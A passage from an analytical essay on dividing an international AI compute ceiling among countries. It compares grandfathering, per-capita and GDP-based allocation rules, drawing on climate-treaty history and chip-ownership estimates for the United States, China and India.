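Epoch AI's ownership data suit the calculation best, because they cover the whole world at one date and already use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, but the MIRI draft uses their speed on 16-bit numbers, so a treaty would have to specify which measure to use.

Koopmanschap and Barten report the totals. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies, which are American, and 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to other owners, some of them smaller American cloud companies, so 15.7 million is a low figure for the United States. Under the general formula, with a worldwide ceiling of 20 million, the American allowance is

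$$20 \times \frac{15.7}{15.7 + 1.12 + 3.36} \approx 15.6 \text{ million}$$

and the Chinese allowance is about 1.1 million. If the ceiling bound only the two countries, they would get 18.7 million and 1.3 million. The ratio is 14 to 1 in both cases.

The next table changes only how chips are attributed. The second row adds the smuggled chips to China's total, using Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. The third row also includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, using the total of about 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026). This row assumes that none of the rented chips has an American owner. The last row applies the customs shares.

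| Baseline | US, worldwide ceiling (millions) | China, worldwide ceiling (millions) | US, two-party ceiling (millions) | China, two-party ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, legal and domestic chips | 15.6 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Owner, with smuggled chips | 15.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| User, with smuggled and rented chips | 15.6 | 2.8 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Territory, customs records | 14.4 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 |

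Even the row most favorable to China gives it less than the 3.4 million it would get if a worldwide ceiling were shared out by GDP at market prices. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the third row could be badly wrong, but the United States would still get far more than China.

A ceiling of 20 million is almost exactly the stock at the end of 2025, so these allowances are close to what each country held then. The stock has grown since, and at a factor of 2.5 a year it would have reached about 32 million by the middle of 2026. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply about 44 million in July, though they may include unfinished sites. The parties would have to switch off roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the world's chips to get down to 20 million.

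### Smuggled chips, weak chips and factories

Smuggled chips are difficult to treat fairly in a baseline. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China's share of the world total is 7 per cent at the low end and 13.5 per cent at the high end. If the baseline included these chips, the United States would be rewarding people who broke its export law. If it excluded them but the ceiling still applied to them, China would start above its limit and have a reason to hide them.

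Hiding chips might work. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the part of enforcement that fails first as the dangerous quantity of chips shrinks. An amnesty would count towards a country's baseline every chip that it declares and lets inspectors see, which would give China a reason to disclose its chips. China's allowance would be perhaps 60 per cent larger, but the United States might well prefer that to a secret stock of unknown size.

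Chips on order are less of a moral problem, but the quantities are large. Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker records the sale, usually on delivery to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not run for weeks or months after that. It leaves out orders and unsold stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists one supplier, Broadcom, as shipping about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than China's total at the end of 2025, so a dispute over one quarter's deliveries could matter more than one over all the smuggled chips. Counting only installed chips that inspectors have seen would exclude orders that exist only on paper, but it would penalise whoever was waiting for a delivery.

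China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power. Its own chips may also perform worse than their rated speed suggests. In 2025 Epoch AI described Huawei's chips as prone to defects and spread across many developers, both of which make large training runs harder. An inspectorate that used rated speed would credit China with more compute than it could use. The error would make no difference at first, because the same chips would use up the extra allowance. China would gain later, when it replaced them with better chips of the same rated speed.

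The choice of unit is just as open to dispute. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that includes memory and connections, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while ordinary 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Countries with the newest chips would gain from a baseline measured in agent capacity.

A baseline could also include the ability to make chips, since a country with factories can rebuild its stock after leaving the treaty. This would lower China's share further. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so negotiators would again have to choose between territory and owner, crediting the chips either to Taiwan or to the United States because Nvidia designs them. It seems better to leave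 factories out of the baseline and limit their output separately, as the MIRI draft would allow.

### Moving the base date by one year

American emissions from fuel rose by about 18 per cent in the twelve years after 1990. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold every year since 2022. Kyoto's negotiators met seven years after their base year of 1990. At its current rate of growth, AI chip capacity would multiply more than 4,000 times in seven years, so after a similar delay a compute baseline would have almost no relation to what anybody held by then.

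A one-year shift already changes the result. If a country's stock grows by a factor $g_i$ during the year and the world's grows by $G$, its share changes from $s_i$ to

$$s_i' = s_i \times \frac{g_i}{G}$$

so a country whose stock doubles while the world's more than triples loses about two-fifths of its share, despite having twice as many chips.

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's customs data, puts the American share of newly supplied compute at roughly 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 72 per cent in 2025. The example below uses 62 per cent for the earlier years and a world stock that grew 3.3-fold to 20.2 million during 2025. China's row is based on the assumptions that the country held 10 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025 and that its own stock had doubled over the year. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies'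 share has fallen over time, but the size of the fall here is invented.

| | Stock, end of 2024 (millions) | Stock, end of 2025 (millions) | Allowance, 2024 base (millions) | Allowance, 2025 base (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.8 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| China (assumed) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Others | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| World | 6.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Setting the baseline a year later gives the United States 1.4 million more H100-equivalents and cuts China's allowance by two-fifths. The shift continued in the first half of 2026, when 78 per cent of new compute went to the United States. Growth may be slowing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold annual growth in the example lowers the American share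 at the end of 2025 only from 69 to 68 per cent, because American companies took most of the new chips at either rate.

An earlier date would help China, much as it helped the central European states to choose a base year before their industries shrank. The best date for China might be just before October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips. But the world then had a tiny fraction of its present stock of them, and shares based on that date would give allowances to companies that have since fallen far behind.

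### Buying ahead of the date

If the parties announce a future base date, every government has a reason to buy chips before it arrives. Under the general formula, the extra allowance from one more chip in the baseline is

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{L}{X}\,(1 - s_i)$$

where $X$ is the world's total holdings and $s_i$ is the buyer's share of them. The factor $1 - s_i$ appears because a new chip raises the buyer's holdings and also the total by which the formula divides. With the ownership figures for the end of 2025, each extra chip would bring the United States 0.22 of a chip in allowance, and China 0.94.

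The incentive to add chips is much stronger for the country that has fewer. If China added a million H100-equivalents and nobody else added any, its allowance would rise from 1.1 million to 2.0 million and the US allowance would fall from 15.6 million to 14.8 million. The United States would presumably respond by buying more chips too, or by tightening export controls. If everyone's holdings grew by the same percentage, the shares would not change, but the parties would have more chips to switch off.

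Setting each party's limit as a percentage of its own baseline, as Kyoto did, would be worse, because each extra chip in the baseline would raise the buyer's allowance by nearly a full chip. The other parties' allowances would stay the same, but the treaty would be less strict.

Padding an emissions baseline means burning fuel that nobody needs, but chips stay useful for years, so a government that stockpiles them to raise its baseline loses little if the treaty fails. Short supply limits stockpiling. CNAS quotes the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as saying that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and one of the main makers of the memory that AI chips need had sold out for 2026. A buyer in a hurry would mostly have to take chips that someone else had ordered.

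Export rules are the nearest test of whether people buy ahead of a limit, but there is little public evidence. According to CSIS, Chinese companies bought 790,000 A800s and H800s, earlier chips that Nvidia adapted to the rules, before the American government banned them in 2023. The total reflects how much they wanted the chips, but not whether they rushed to buy them before the ban. The only clear sign of trading timed to a limit is a small case in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It describes a finding by C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, likely in preparation for the tighter controls of April. That is around 280 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by a large smuggling case in Epoch AI's data.

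Rule-makers can also prevent a rush by giving little notice. The American government issued its rule on rented compute on November 16, 2026 and put it into force three days later. Treaty negotiators cannot do that, because their talks are public and take months or years. They can only count chips as of a past date, preferably one before anyone took the talks seriously.

Setting the base year in the past does not help countries that held back before it. Suppose two countries each emit 100 tonnes, and one of them cuts to 80 before the base year. If a treaty then limits both to 92 per cent of their baselines, the early mover may emit 73.6 tonnes and the other 92, even though the early mover has already used up its cheapest cuts. For compute, the clearest case of restraint so far is China's. CNAS reports that customs officials told agents not to bring H200s into the country, and that the authorities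 told companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary". Their aim was probably to support Chinese chipmakers, not to make AI safer, but the missing chips would lower China's baseline, and so its allowance, just as they would for a government that slowed its AI industry for safety reasons.

China's baseline is also small because American export controls have kept the best chips out of the country since 2022, whereas India emitted little in 1990 because it was poor. A government that forbids others to buy chips has not met Bovens's condition of leaving enough and as good for them. A defender of grandfathering could fairly answer that chips are manufactured goods, which their makers may refuse to sell, and not a natural common. But a defender who says this gives up the comparison with land and fish on which Bovens's argument rests.

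Knight's argument from the burden of change is stronger, because companies have signed contracts and built services around the chips they have. But with the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it at any date is less than a year old. People have had much less time to adapt to those chips than Australians had to build their towns around cars and coal, so the bonus for existing holders should be smaller than the one Knight would give a high emitter.

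## Allocation by population: equal amounts per person

If existing holdings deserve little weight, the simplest alternative is to ignore them and give every person the same amount. Climate writers call this per-capita allocation. Most of its supporters argue that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody is born with a better claim to it than anyone else.

### From a quarrel over carbon sinks to Kyoto

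The claim became prominent through a dispute about accounting. In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research organisation, published a ranking that put India among the countries contributing most to global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit. WRI had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, while Agarwal and Narain credited it in proportion to population.

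Suppose one country has 10 million people and emits 80 tonnes, another has 40 million people and emits 20 tonnes, and nature absorbs 50 of the 100 tonnes. If the countries share credit for the absorbed tonnes in proportion to their emissions, they get 40 and 10 tonnes, and each has a net contribution of half what it emits. If they share it in proportion to population, the high emitter gets only 10 tonnes of credit and its net contribution is 70. The low emitter gets 40, twice what it emits. By this reasoning Agarwal and Narain concluded that "India can double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the world's climate".

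*Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, an early critical review on India Environment Portal, objected that population has nothing to do with natural sinks and that the quotas of fast-growing countries would rise over time. It still saw justice in the political complaint about who should carry the burden of cuts. The objection about sinks applies equally to WRI's method, which applied grandfathering to the sinks, because a country's emissions don't make the ocean its property either.

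In March 1995 Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, wrote to the other delegations before the first conference of the climate convention to complain that there had been no significant progress. *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), from the Global Commons Institute, a British group that campaigned for equal shares, opens with his letter. At Kyoto, India and China argued for allowances per person and opposed emissions trading until the parties had agreed who was entitled to what. The treaty permitted trading anyway and left the rules for later.

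The United States then refused to ratify without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. In *Equity and Greenhouse Gas Responsibility in Climate Change Policy*, published in *Science*, Baer, Holdren and colleagues (2000) warned that this demand could block the whole treaty. They thought developing countries could not reasonably limit their emissions without the promise of a fair share later, and proposed a gradual move to equal emission rights for every person. *Noise and a sane voice*, a commentary on the India Environment Portal, welcomed the article and noted that John Holdren sat on President Clinton's committee of science advisers.

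The argument for equal amounts per person is partly a prediction about what poor countries will sign, just as the realist case for grandfathering is a prediction about what rich countries will sign. If both predictions are right, no single rule will get both rich and poor countries to sign.

### Counting past emissions

Equal shares from now on would leave the past out of the calculation. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, notes in its 2001 assessment that past use can count in opposite ways: as the source of a right, which is grandfathering, or as a "natural debt" to those who used less. The cumulative version of per-capita allocation takes the debt seriously. It adds past emissions to the future limit, divides the sum by population, and subtracts what each country has already emitted:

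$$A_i = (H + L) \times \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j} - h_i$$

Here $H$ is the world's past emissions, $h_i$ is the country's own, $P_i$ is its population, and $L$ is the limit on future emissions.

Suppose two countries with equal populations have emitted 80 and 20 tonnes and may emit 100 more between them. Equal shares from now on would give each 50. Under the cumulative rule, the total is 200 and each country's lifetime share is 100, so the high emitter has 20 tonnes left and the low emitter 80. If the high emitter had already emitted 160, the lifetime share would be 140. Its allowance would then be minus 20, so it would have to buy allowances before emitting anything.

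The philosopher Peter Singer and the Chinese climate-policy researcher Teng Fei compare the rules using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For emissions from 1850 to 2050, it is 0 by construction under the cumulative rule, about 0.4 under equal shares from now on, and roughly 0.7 under grandfathering. Singer and Teng infer that the dispute over historical responsibility concerns about 40 per cent of the allowable emissions over those two centuries. But that figure is an upper bound, because the share that would have to be reallocated to reach equality is never larger than the Gini coefficient and usually smaller.

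### The Chinese proposals of 2008 to 2011

China stood to benefit from the cumulative version. China Daily (2008), citing a government white paper, reported that the country had produced 8 per cent of the world's fuel emissions between 1904 and 2004 and ranked 92nd in cumulative emissions per person, although it was by then one of the largest emitters. Over the next three years, several Chinese research institutes developed formulas based on cumulative emissions per person and used them to calculate national figures.

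The most detailed proposal came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences a few months before the Copenhagen conference. In *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentration by 2050*, Ding, Duan and colleagues (2009) set a limit of 470 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2050, compared with about 380 in 2005. They assumed that nature would keep absorbing 54 per cent of emissions, and subtracted an estimate for emissions from land clearing. That left 1,278 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels for 2006 to 2050, or 4.36 tonnes a year for each of the 6.5 billion people alive in 2005. For each past year since 1900, they multiplied the world's average emissions per person by each country's population and subtracted the country's actual emissions.

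The next table converts their results from carbon to carbon dioxide. The last column starts the count in 1990 and is calculated from the figures they publish for each past period.

| Allowance for 2006–2050 (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Population only | Counting emissions since 1900 | Counting emissions since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58.8 | −199.1 | −9.5 |
| Germany | 16.2 | −35.0 | 7.9 |
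| China | 257.5 | 403.0 | 280.2 |
| India | 222.5 | 364.0 | 268.4 |

The United States had used up its entire allowance for 1900 to 2050 by 1963. It would be in debt even if the count began in 1990, when governments were already negotiating about the climate, so it could not use earlier ignorance as an excuse. With the 1990 start, Germany would move from a large debt to a small credit. Ding and colleagues chose 1900 because older data are poor. They admit that rich countries have some grounds for asking for a later start, since other countries benefited from technology that rich countries developed while emitting.

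The cumulative rule raises China's share of the world's future emissions from 20 to almost 32 per cent. Even so, Ding and colleagues estimated that China would exceed its allowance by about 63 billion tonnes if its emissions per person rose to Japan's 2005 level by 2035 and then fell to France's by 2050. In a companion paper, *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues* (2009), they simulated seven plans from bodies such as the IPCC and the OECD. These plans would have allowed developed countries 2.3 to 6.7 times the future emissions per head of developing countries, even though developed countries' past emissions per head were already 7.5 times as high.

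A second Chinese scheme, described by Pan, Chen and Li in *Balancing the carbon budget*, covers payment in more detail. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed it, and the academy's research centre presented it at the 2008 climate talks in Poland. Each country's budget is 2.33 tonnes a year from 1900 to 2050 for every person living there in 2005. On this measure the United States was overdrawn 3.2 times, while China had used 28 per cent of its budget and India 10 per cent. Countries in deficit would first set their debts against their own future budgets, then obtain the rest from countries with a surplus.

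Pan and colleagues would charge less for old emissions than for recent ones. Emissions from before 1990 would cost $5 a tonne, paid voluntarily, because the emitters did not know about the harm. Emissions from 1990 to 2004 would cost $10 a tonne, with compulsory payment. Transfers to meet basic needs up to 2050 would cost $5 a tonne, also compulsory. Ding and colleagues had valued everything at $20 a tonne, which put the American debt alone at $4 trillion. Pan and colleagues give a total of $4.15 trillion for all countries, although their three amounts add up to about $3.25 trillion.

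After all the transfers, annual emissions per person would still be 7.63 tonnes in the United States and 1.61 tonnes in the developing countries that supplied the allowances, so the equal budget determines who pays without making actual emissions equal.

A third institution, the government's own Development Research Centre, worked along similar lines. Its *Greenhouse gas emissions reduction* (2016) criticises some rival plans for replacing Kyoto as based on the particular interests of certain countries. Critics could say the same of a plan that gives China almost a third of the world's remaining emissions. In *Equitable access to sustainable development* (2011), a set of slides for the climate conference in Durban, the Centre and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences denied that the scheme served any one country. They calculated that China's emissions in 2049 would be 2.7 times those of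 2007 if it repeated Japan's development, and called China's emission space obviously insufficient. They also allowed adjustments outside the formula for small countries, islands and countries that emit a lot to make goods for export, and China would be an obvious candidate for the last of these.

### Objections from cost, other goods and need

The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein criticise per-capita allocation in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009). They think it would cost the United States so much that it would refuse to join. According to Ding and colleagues' figures, Americans emitted about 19.3 tonnes each in 2005, so an allowance of 4.36 tonnes would require them to cut emissions by 77 per cent or pay others for the difference.

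Posner and Sunstein add that population is a poor guide to need. A rich country and a poor one with the same population get the same allowance, and the allowances go to governments, which may not pass the benefit on to poor citizens. If the aim is to help the poor, they say, direct aid would do it better. A supporter can answer that equal shares are an entitlement, not a form of aid. Someone who owns half of a field is entitled to half of the harvest whether or not he is poor, and the other owner can't keep that half on the grounds that charity would reach needier people.

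Their other complaint, which Agarwal and Narain's early critic had also raised, is that governments lose a reason to slow population growth if allowances follow population. Ding and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both avoid this by dividing future emissions according to 2005 populations. Governments seem unlikely to encourage births to gain permits anyway. Fixing the population figures does hurt countries that grow afterwards, and India's population has grown much faster than China's since 2005.

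In *Just Emissions*, Caney objects to distributing the right to emit in isolation from everything else that people have. People value emissions only as a means to things like heat, food and transport, and a person with plenty of other resources or access to clean energy needs a smaller allowance to get them. So equality in this one good has no special importance, and a fair overall distribution might give the poor more than an equal share of it. This objection is strong against equal shares as an ideal but weaker against equal shares in a treaty, because climate negotiators have no authority to redistribute everything else.

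People also need different amounts of energy to live equally well. A house in northern China needs heating that a house in Kerala doesn't. Pan's institute accepted this in Dialogue Earth's *Towards a global climate regime*, where it said that giving priority to basic needs means allowances should reflect differences in natural environment. But once negotiators adjust for climate, countries will ask for adjustments for distance, poor soil and old houses too, and the formula will start to lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

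In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue argues that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries, whatever their average emissions. An equal allowance ignores this distinction, since it treats a tonne from a rice field and a tonne from a sports car alike. Ding and colleagues use the same distinction to argue against carbon tariffs. They point out that in 2006 industry used 44 per cent of China's energy, and homes and transport 39 per cent, compared with 18 and 58 per cent in the United States. These figures show that China was still building its cities and factories, but not that its emissions were for subsistence, because some of those factories made luxuries for export.

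Shue's distinction also raises a concern about trade. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, the selling countries end up at 1.61 tonnes per person, below the 2.33 to which the scheme entitles everyone. If some people in those countries still lack electricity, their governments would be selling what Shue thinks nobody should have to give up.

### Nobody made the atmosphere, but somebody made the chips

The moral case for equal shares depends on the atmosphere being a commons that nobody produced. AI chips, however, are designed by Nvidia, made by TSMC, and paid for by companies such as Google. A farmer in Bihar has no more claim to an equal part of Google's chips than to an equal part of its offices. This difference weakens the usual argument for equal shares even more than it weakens Bovens's case for grandfathering.

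The strongest reply to the objection that chips are manufactured and owned is that a compute ceiling divides permission to create risk, not the chips themselves. Similarly, Agarwal and Narain proposed dividing the right to release gas into air that everyone breathes, not the power stations that release it. The parties to a ceiling decide how much risk from AI the world should accept, and people in Lagos bear that risk as much as people in California. No company created the world's tolerance for that risk, so none can claim most of it merely because it bought the most machines.

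This argument is an inference from the climate case, and no author appears to have made it for dividing a compute ceiling among countries. One weakness is that sharing out chips is a crude way to share out risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the danger from a chip depends on its use. A million chips recommending videos may be harmless, while 100,000 training a new model may be dangerous.

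The other weakness is that exposure to a risk doesn't obviously entitle people to create the same risk. If American data centres endanger Nigerians, the natural remedies are protection, a vote on the limit, or compensation. A right to run equally dangerous data centres in Nigeria is an odd remedy, though it makes more sense as compensation if Nigeria can sell it. So the reply defeats the claim that ownership settles everything, but the case for equal shares needs a further argument.

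Caney's objection is also stronger when applied to compute. A hospital in Chennai can use an AI model that runs in Virginia, so its patients may benefit even if India has no chips. The Indian government might answer that a foreign supplier can cut off the service, a risk that American export controls make credible. Shue's distinction gives a government less support here, since hardly anyone yet needs AI to survive, but it might justify a small reserve for medicine and public services.

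### Allowances for the United States, China and India

Dividing a worldwide ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents equally gives about 2.4 per thousand people. The table uses the United Nations population projections for 2025, in which India has 1,464 million people. The last two columns show what the allowances would be if only the named countries joined.

| | Population (millions) | Worldwide ceiling (millions of H100-equivalents) | US, China and India only | US and China only |
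|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 0.84 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| China | 1,416 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| India | 1,464 | 3.6 | 9.1 | no limit |
| Rest of the world | 5,005 | 12.2 | no limit | no limit |

The large American companies held 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the United States would have to switch off about 95 per cent of them or obtain other countries' allowances. Ding and colleagues' climate figures imply a much smaller cut of 77 per cent. In 1990 the average American emitted about ten times as much as the average Chinese person, whereas at the end of 2025 the United States held more than fifty times as much computing power per person as China, counting by owner.

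At about $31,000 per H100, the idle chips would have cost about $460 billion. That is probably too high, because newer chips deliver more computing power for the money, but it explains why an American negotiator would be unlikely to consider equal shares per person. A small, rich country that hosts other people's data centres would be hit just as hard. The United Arab Emirates, with about 11 million people, would get about 27,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of one very large data centre.

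The rule has practical advantages over grandfathering. Nobody could enlarge an allowance by stockpiling chips, and the parties would not have to decide whether smuggled chips belong in a baseline, though they would still have to count chips to check compliance. The choice of year also matters less. With the 2005 populations that Ding and colleagues used, China would receive 4.0 million H100-equivalents and India 3.5 million, so a difference of twenty years changes China's allowance by about 15 per cent, whereas moving the grandfathering date by one year changed it by two-fifths in the earlier example.

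### Whether past computing is a debt

A cumulative rule for compute would need a reason to count a country's past use against its share. For carbon dioxide, the reason is that part of a tonne emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet. A calculation done in 2020 has no comparable lasting effect. The electricity it used may have caused emissions, but climate accounts already include those.

Past computing leaves behind trained models and knowledge. Developers can copy or steal a dangerous model, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the next one, by a factor of three a year in the figure Scher and colleagues cite. In that sense American companies have used up some of the world's margin of safety. This too is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect. The same knowledge helped people elsewhere, and Ding and colleagues' concession about shared technology applies more strongly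 here than to steam engines and steel.

AI computing also has a very short history. If the stock of AI chips had always grown 3.3-fold a year and every chip had run constantly, all the work done up to the end of 2025 would equal what the chips in place at that date could do in about ten months. American emissions from 1900 to 2005, by contrast, equal 54 years of emissions at the 2005 rate.

Even so, a cumulative rule would leave the United States with a heavy debt, because its equal share is so small. If owners' shares had always been what they were at the end of 2025, American companies would have used about 12.4 million H100-equivalents for a year beyond their country's equal share. The United States would need nearly fifteen years of its allowance to work that off. China would gain a credit worth only about seven months of its allowance.

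### Permits without chips

India could not come close to using its allowance of 3.6 million H100-equivalents, because all owners outside China and the large American companies together held only about 3.4 million at the end of 2025.

If the parties could not trade allowances, the world would use at most 5.3 million of its 20 million H100-equivalents until factories had supplied the rest. The United States would drop to 0.84 million, and other countries could run only the chips they had, about 4.5 million in all. If the parties could trade, the surplus of nearly 15 million allowances would be almost exactly what American companies needed to keep their chips running. That surplus would be almost three-quarters of all allowances, whereas Russia's under the Kyoto Protocol was about a quarter of its own allowances. It would come from poverty and export controls rather than from economic collapse,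 as Russia's did.

A country that wants to use its allowance rather than sell it needs a chip supplier. American law restricts what Nvidia may send to China, and allocating by population would not change that. China's domestic and legally bought chips came to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so on paper it could triple its holdings. Doing so would depend on Huawei's factories, on smugglers, or on the American government allowing sales. For China or India, an allowance without a right to buy chips might be worth little more than what an American company would pay for it.

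## Allocation by economic output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a better guide than population to how many chips a country could buy and use, so allocating allowances in proportion to GDP rather than population would leave fewer permits in countries without chips. Climate writers have used GDP in opposite ways. Some formulas treat it as a claim to emissions and let larger economies emit more, while others treat it as a measure of ability to pay and require richer countries to cut more.

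### The same GDP as a claim and as a duty

Suppose two countries have equal populations and each emits 50 tonnes. One has a GDP of 80 and the other a GDP of 20, and they agree to limit their joint emissions to 60 tonnes. If GDP is a claim, it takes the place of $x$ in the general formula:

$$A_i = L \times \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

where $Y_i$ is the country's GDP. The rich country may emit 48 tonnes and the poor one 12. If GDP measures ability to pay, the formula divides the cut instead of the limit:

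$$A_i = E_i - (E - L) \times \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

where $E_i$ is what the country emits now and $E$ is the present total. The two countries have to cut 40 tonnes between them. The rich one cuts 32 and keeps 18, while the poor one cuts 8 and keeps 42.

Defenders of allocation by economic output usually argue that it rewards efficiency. A country that produces a lot while burning little fuel keeps its allowance, and a wasteful one has to improve. Miketa and Schrattenholzer calculated what equal emissions per dollar of GDP would mean in 2050. The United States could emit 4.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost as much as in 1990, compared with 1.4 billion under equal emissions per person. China could emit 4.6 billion tonnes instead of 5.8 billion, and its allowance would be that large only because the calculation assumes that its economy grows by 6.1 per cent a year for sixty years.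 To reach the common level, Japan would have to cut its emissions per dollar by 8 per cent from 1990, and China by 95 per cent.

Miketa and Schrattenholzer object that allocating by GDP puts a heavy burden on poorer countries, whose economies usually emit more per dollar. Rich countries also have a large GDP partly because they burned a lot of fuel in the past, so allocating by GDP indirectly counts some of the past emissions that opponents of grandfathering want to exclude.

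The case for ability to pay resembles the case for a progressive income tax. It depends on income per person, and total GDP is a bad substitute because a country with many poor people can still have a large economy. Miketa and Schrattenholzer review a formula, which Ringius and colleagues proposed for rich countries in 1998, that can avoid this problem by making each country's percentage cut proportional to its GDP per head.

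Kyoto's targets had little connection with income. Switzerland and Romania both accepted a cut of 8 per cent, although average income was about 27 times higher in Switzerland. *Rethinking the Kyoto Emissions Targets* (Babiker and Eckaus, 2000) used an economic model to compare the treaty with other ways of reaching the same total emissions in 2010. One alternative divided the costs as the United Nations divides its budget, with every member paying something and richer members paying more per head. It would have cost the United States 0.55 per cent of its national income and China 0.12 per cent. Equal percentage cuts for all countries would have cost the United States 0.13 per cent and China 1.01 per cent.

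The UN method would also have been cheaper for the world, at about $188 billion against $337 billion for Kyoto, because developing countries would have taken part and their emissions cuts cost less. Babiker and Eckaus conclude that the industrialised countries could have paid the developing ones to join and still saved money. This is a good argument for including developing countries, but it depends on the industrialised ones paying them.

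### Limits on emissions per unit of output

Some governments have set limits that move with GDP. An intensity target limits the ratio of emissions to output, so a country may emit more as its economy grows. Baumert, Blanchard and colleagues (2002), in *Building on the Kyoto Protocol*, write the general form as

$$A = I \times Y^{\alpha}$$

where $I$ is the agreed intensity and $\alpha$ determines how strongly the allowance responds to growth. With $\alpha = 1$, an economy that grows by 21 per cent may emit 21 per cent more. Argentina, which designed a voluntary target in 1999, chose $\alpha = 0.5$, the square root, so the same growth would allow only 10 per cent more.

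President George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, announced an intensity target in February 2002. The United States would lower its emissions from 183 to 151 tonnes of carbon equivalent per million dollars of GDP by 2012, a cut of about 18 per cent. According to the White House plan, published by the federal climate research programme (USGCRP), this approach allows emissions cuts without the economic harm of a "rigid emission cap". Intensity is also a more practical subject for talks with developing countries, according to the plan, because nobody can predict how fast they will grow.

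China's cabinet had much the same motive in November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen conference, when it promised to cut carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. It described this as "a voluntary action", according to China Daily's *China to cut 40 to 45% GDP unit carbon by 2020* (2009). SHINE's *China displays the initiative in emission goals* describes the aim as keeping the economy growing fast while reining in pollution. Unlike the other government, which feared the cost of a cap to a rich economy, China's feared that a cap would stop a poor one from catching up.

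Critics of both targets pointed out that total emissions could still rise. If intensity has to fall by a fraction $r$ over $n$ years, emissions may grow whenever the economy grows faster than

$$g^* = (1 - r)^{-1/n} - 1$$

The table applies this to both targets and to China's latest one, which Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030 under new climate plan* (2026) describes.

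| Target | Period | Cut in intensity | Emissions may rise if GDP grows by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | 10 years | 18% | 2.0% a year |
| China, 2009 | 15 years | 40–45% | 3.5–4.1% a year |
| China, 2026 | 5 years | 17% | 3.8% a year |

The White House expected the American economy to grow by about 3 per cent a year. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, calculated that emissions could therefore rise by 12 per cent in ten years under the target. It added that American emissions intensity had already fallen by 21 per cent in the 1980s and 16 per cent in the 1990s, so the target roughly continued the existing trend. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that meeting the target would leave total emissions over the period only 2 per cent lower than otherwise expected. The Dutch environmental assessment agency called the target "modest at best"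 in *An evaluation of the level of ambition and implications of the Bush Climate Change Initiative*.

American emissions did not rise as the critics had feared. Bush (2007), in *Statement on the Energy Information Administration's Report*, announced that intensity had fallen by 4.2 per cent in 2006 alone. Total emissions then dropped sharply in 2008 and 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Scientific American's *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions Fall 10% Since 2005* reports that by 2012 they were nearly 10 per cent below the 2005 level. The country therefore probably met the target. If emissions had grown by 4 per cent between 2002 and 2005, GDP growth of only 14 per cent over the whole decade would have been enough to meet it. But the voluntary target deserves little credit, because a recession and a switch from coal to gas explain much of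 the fall.

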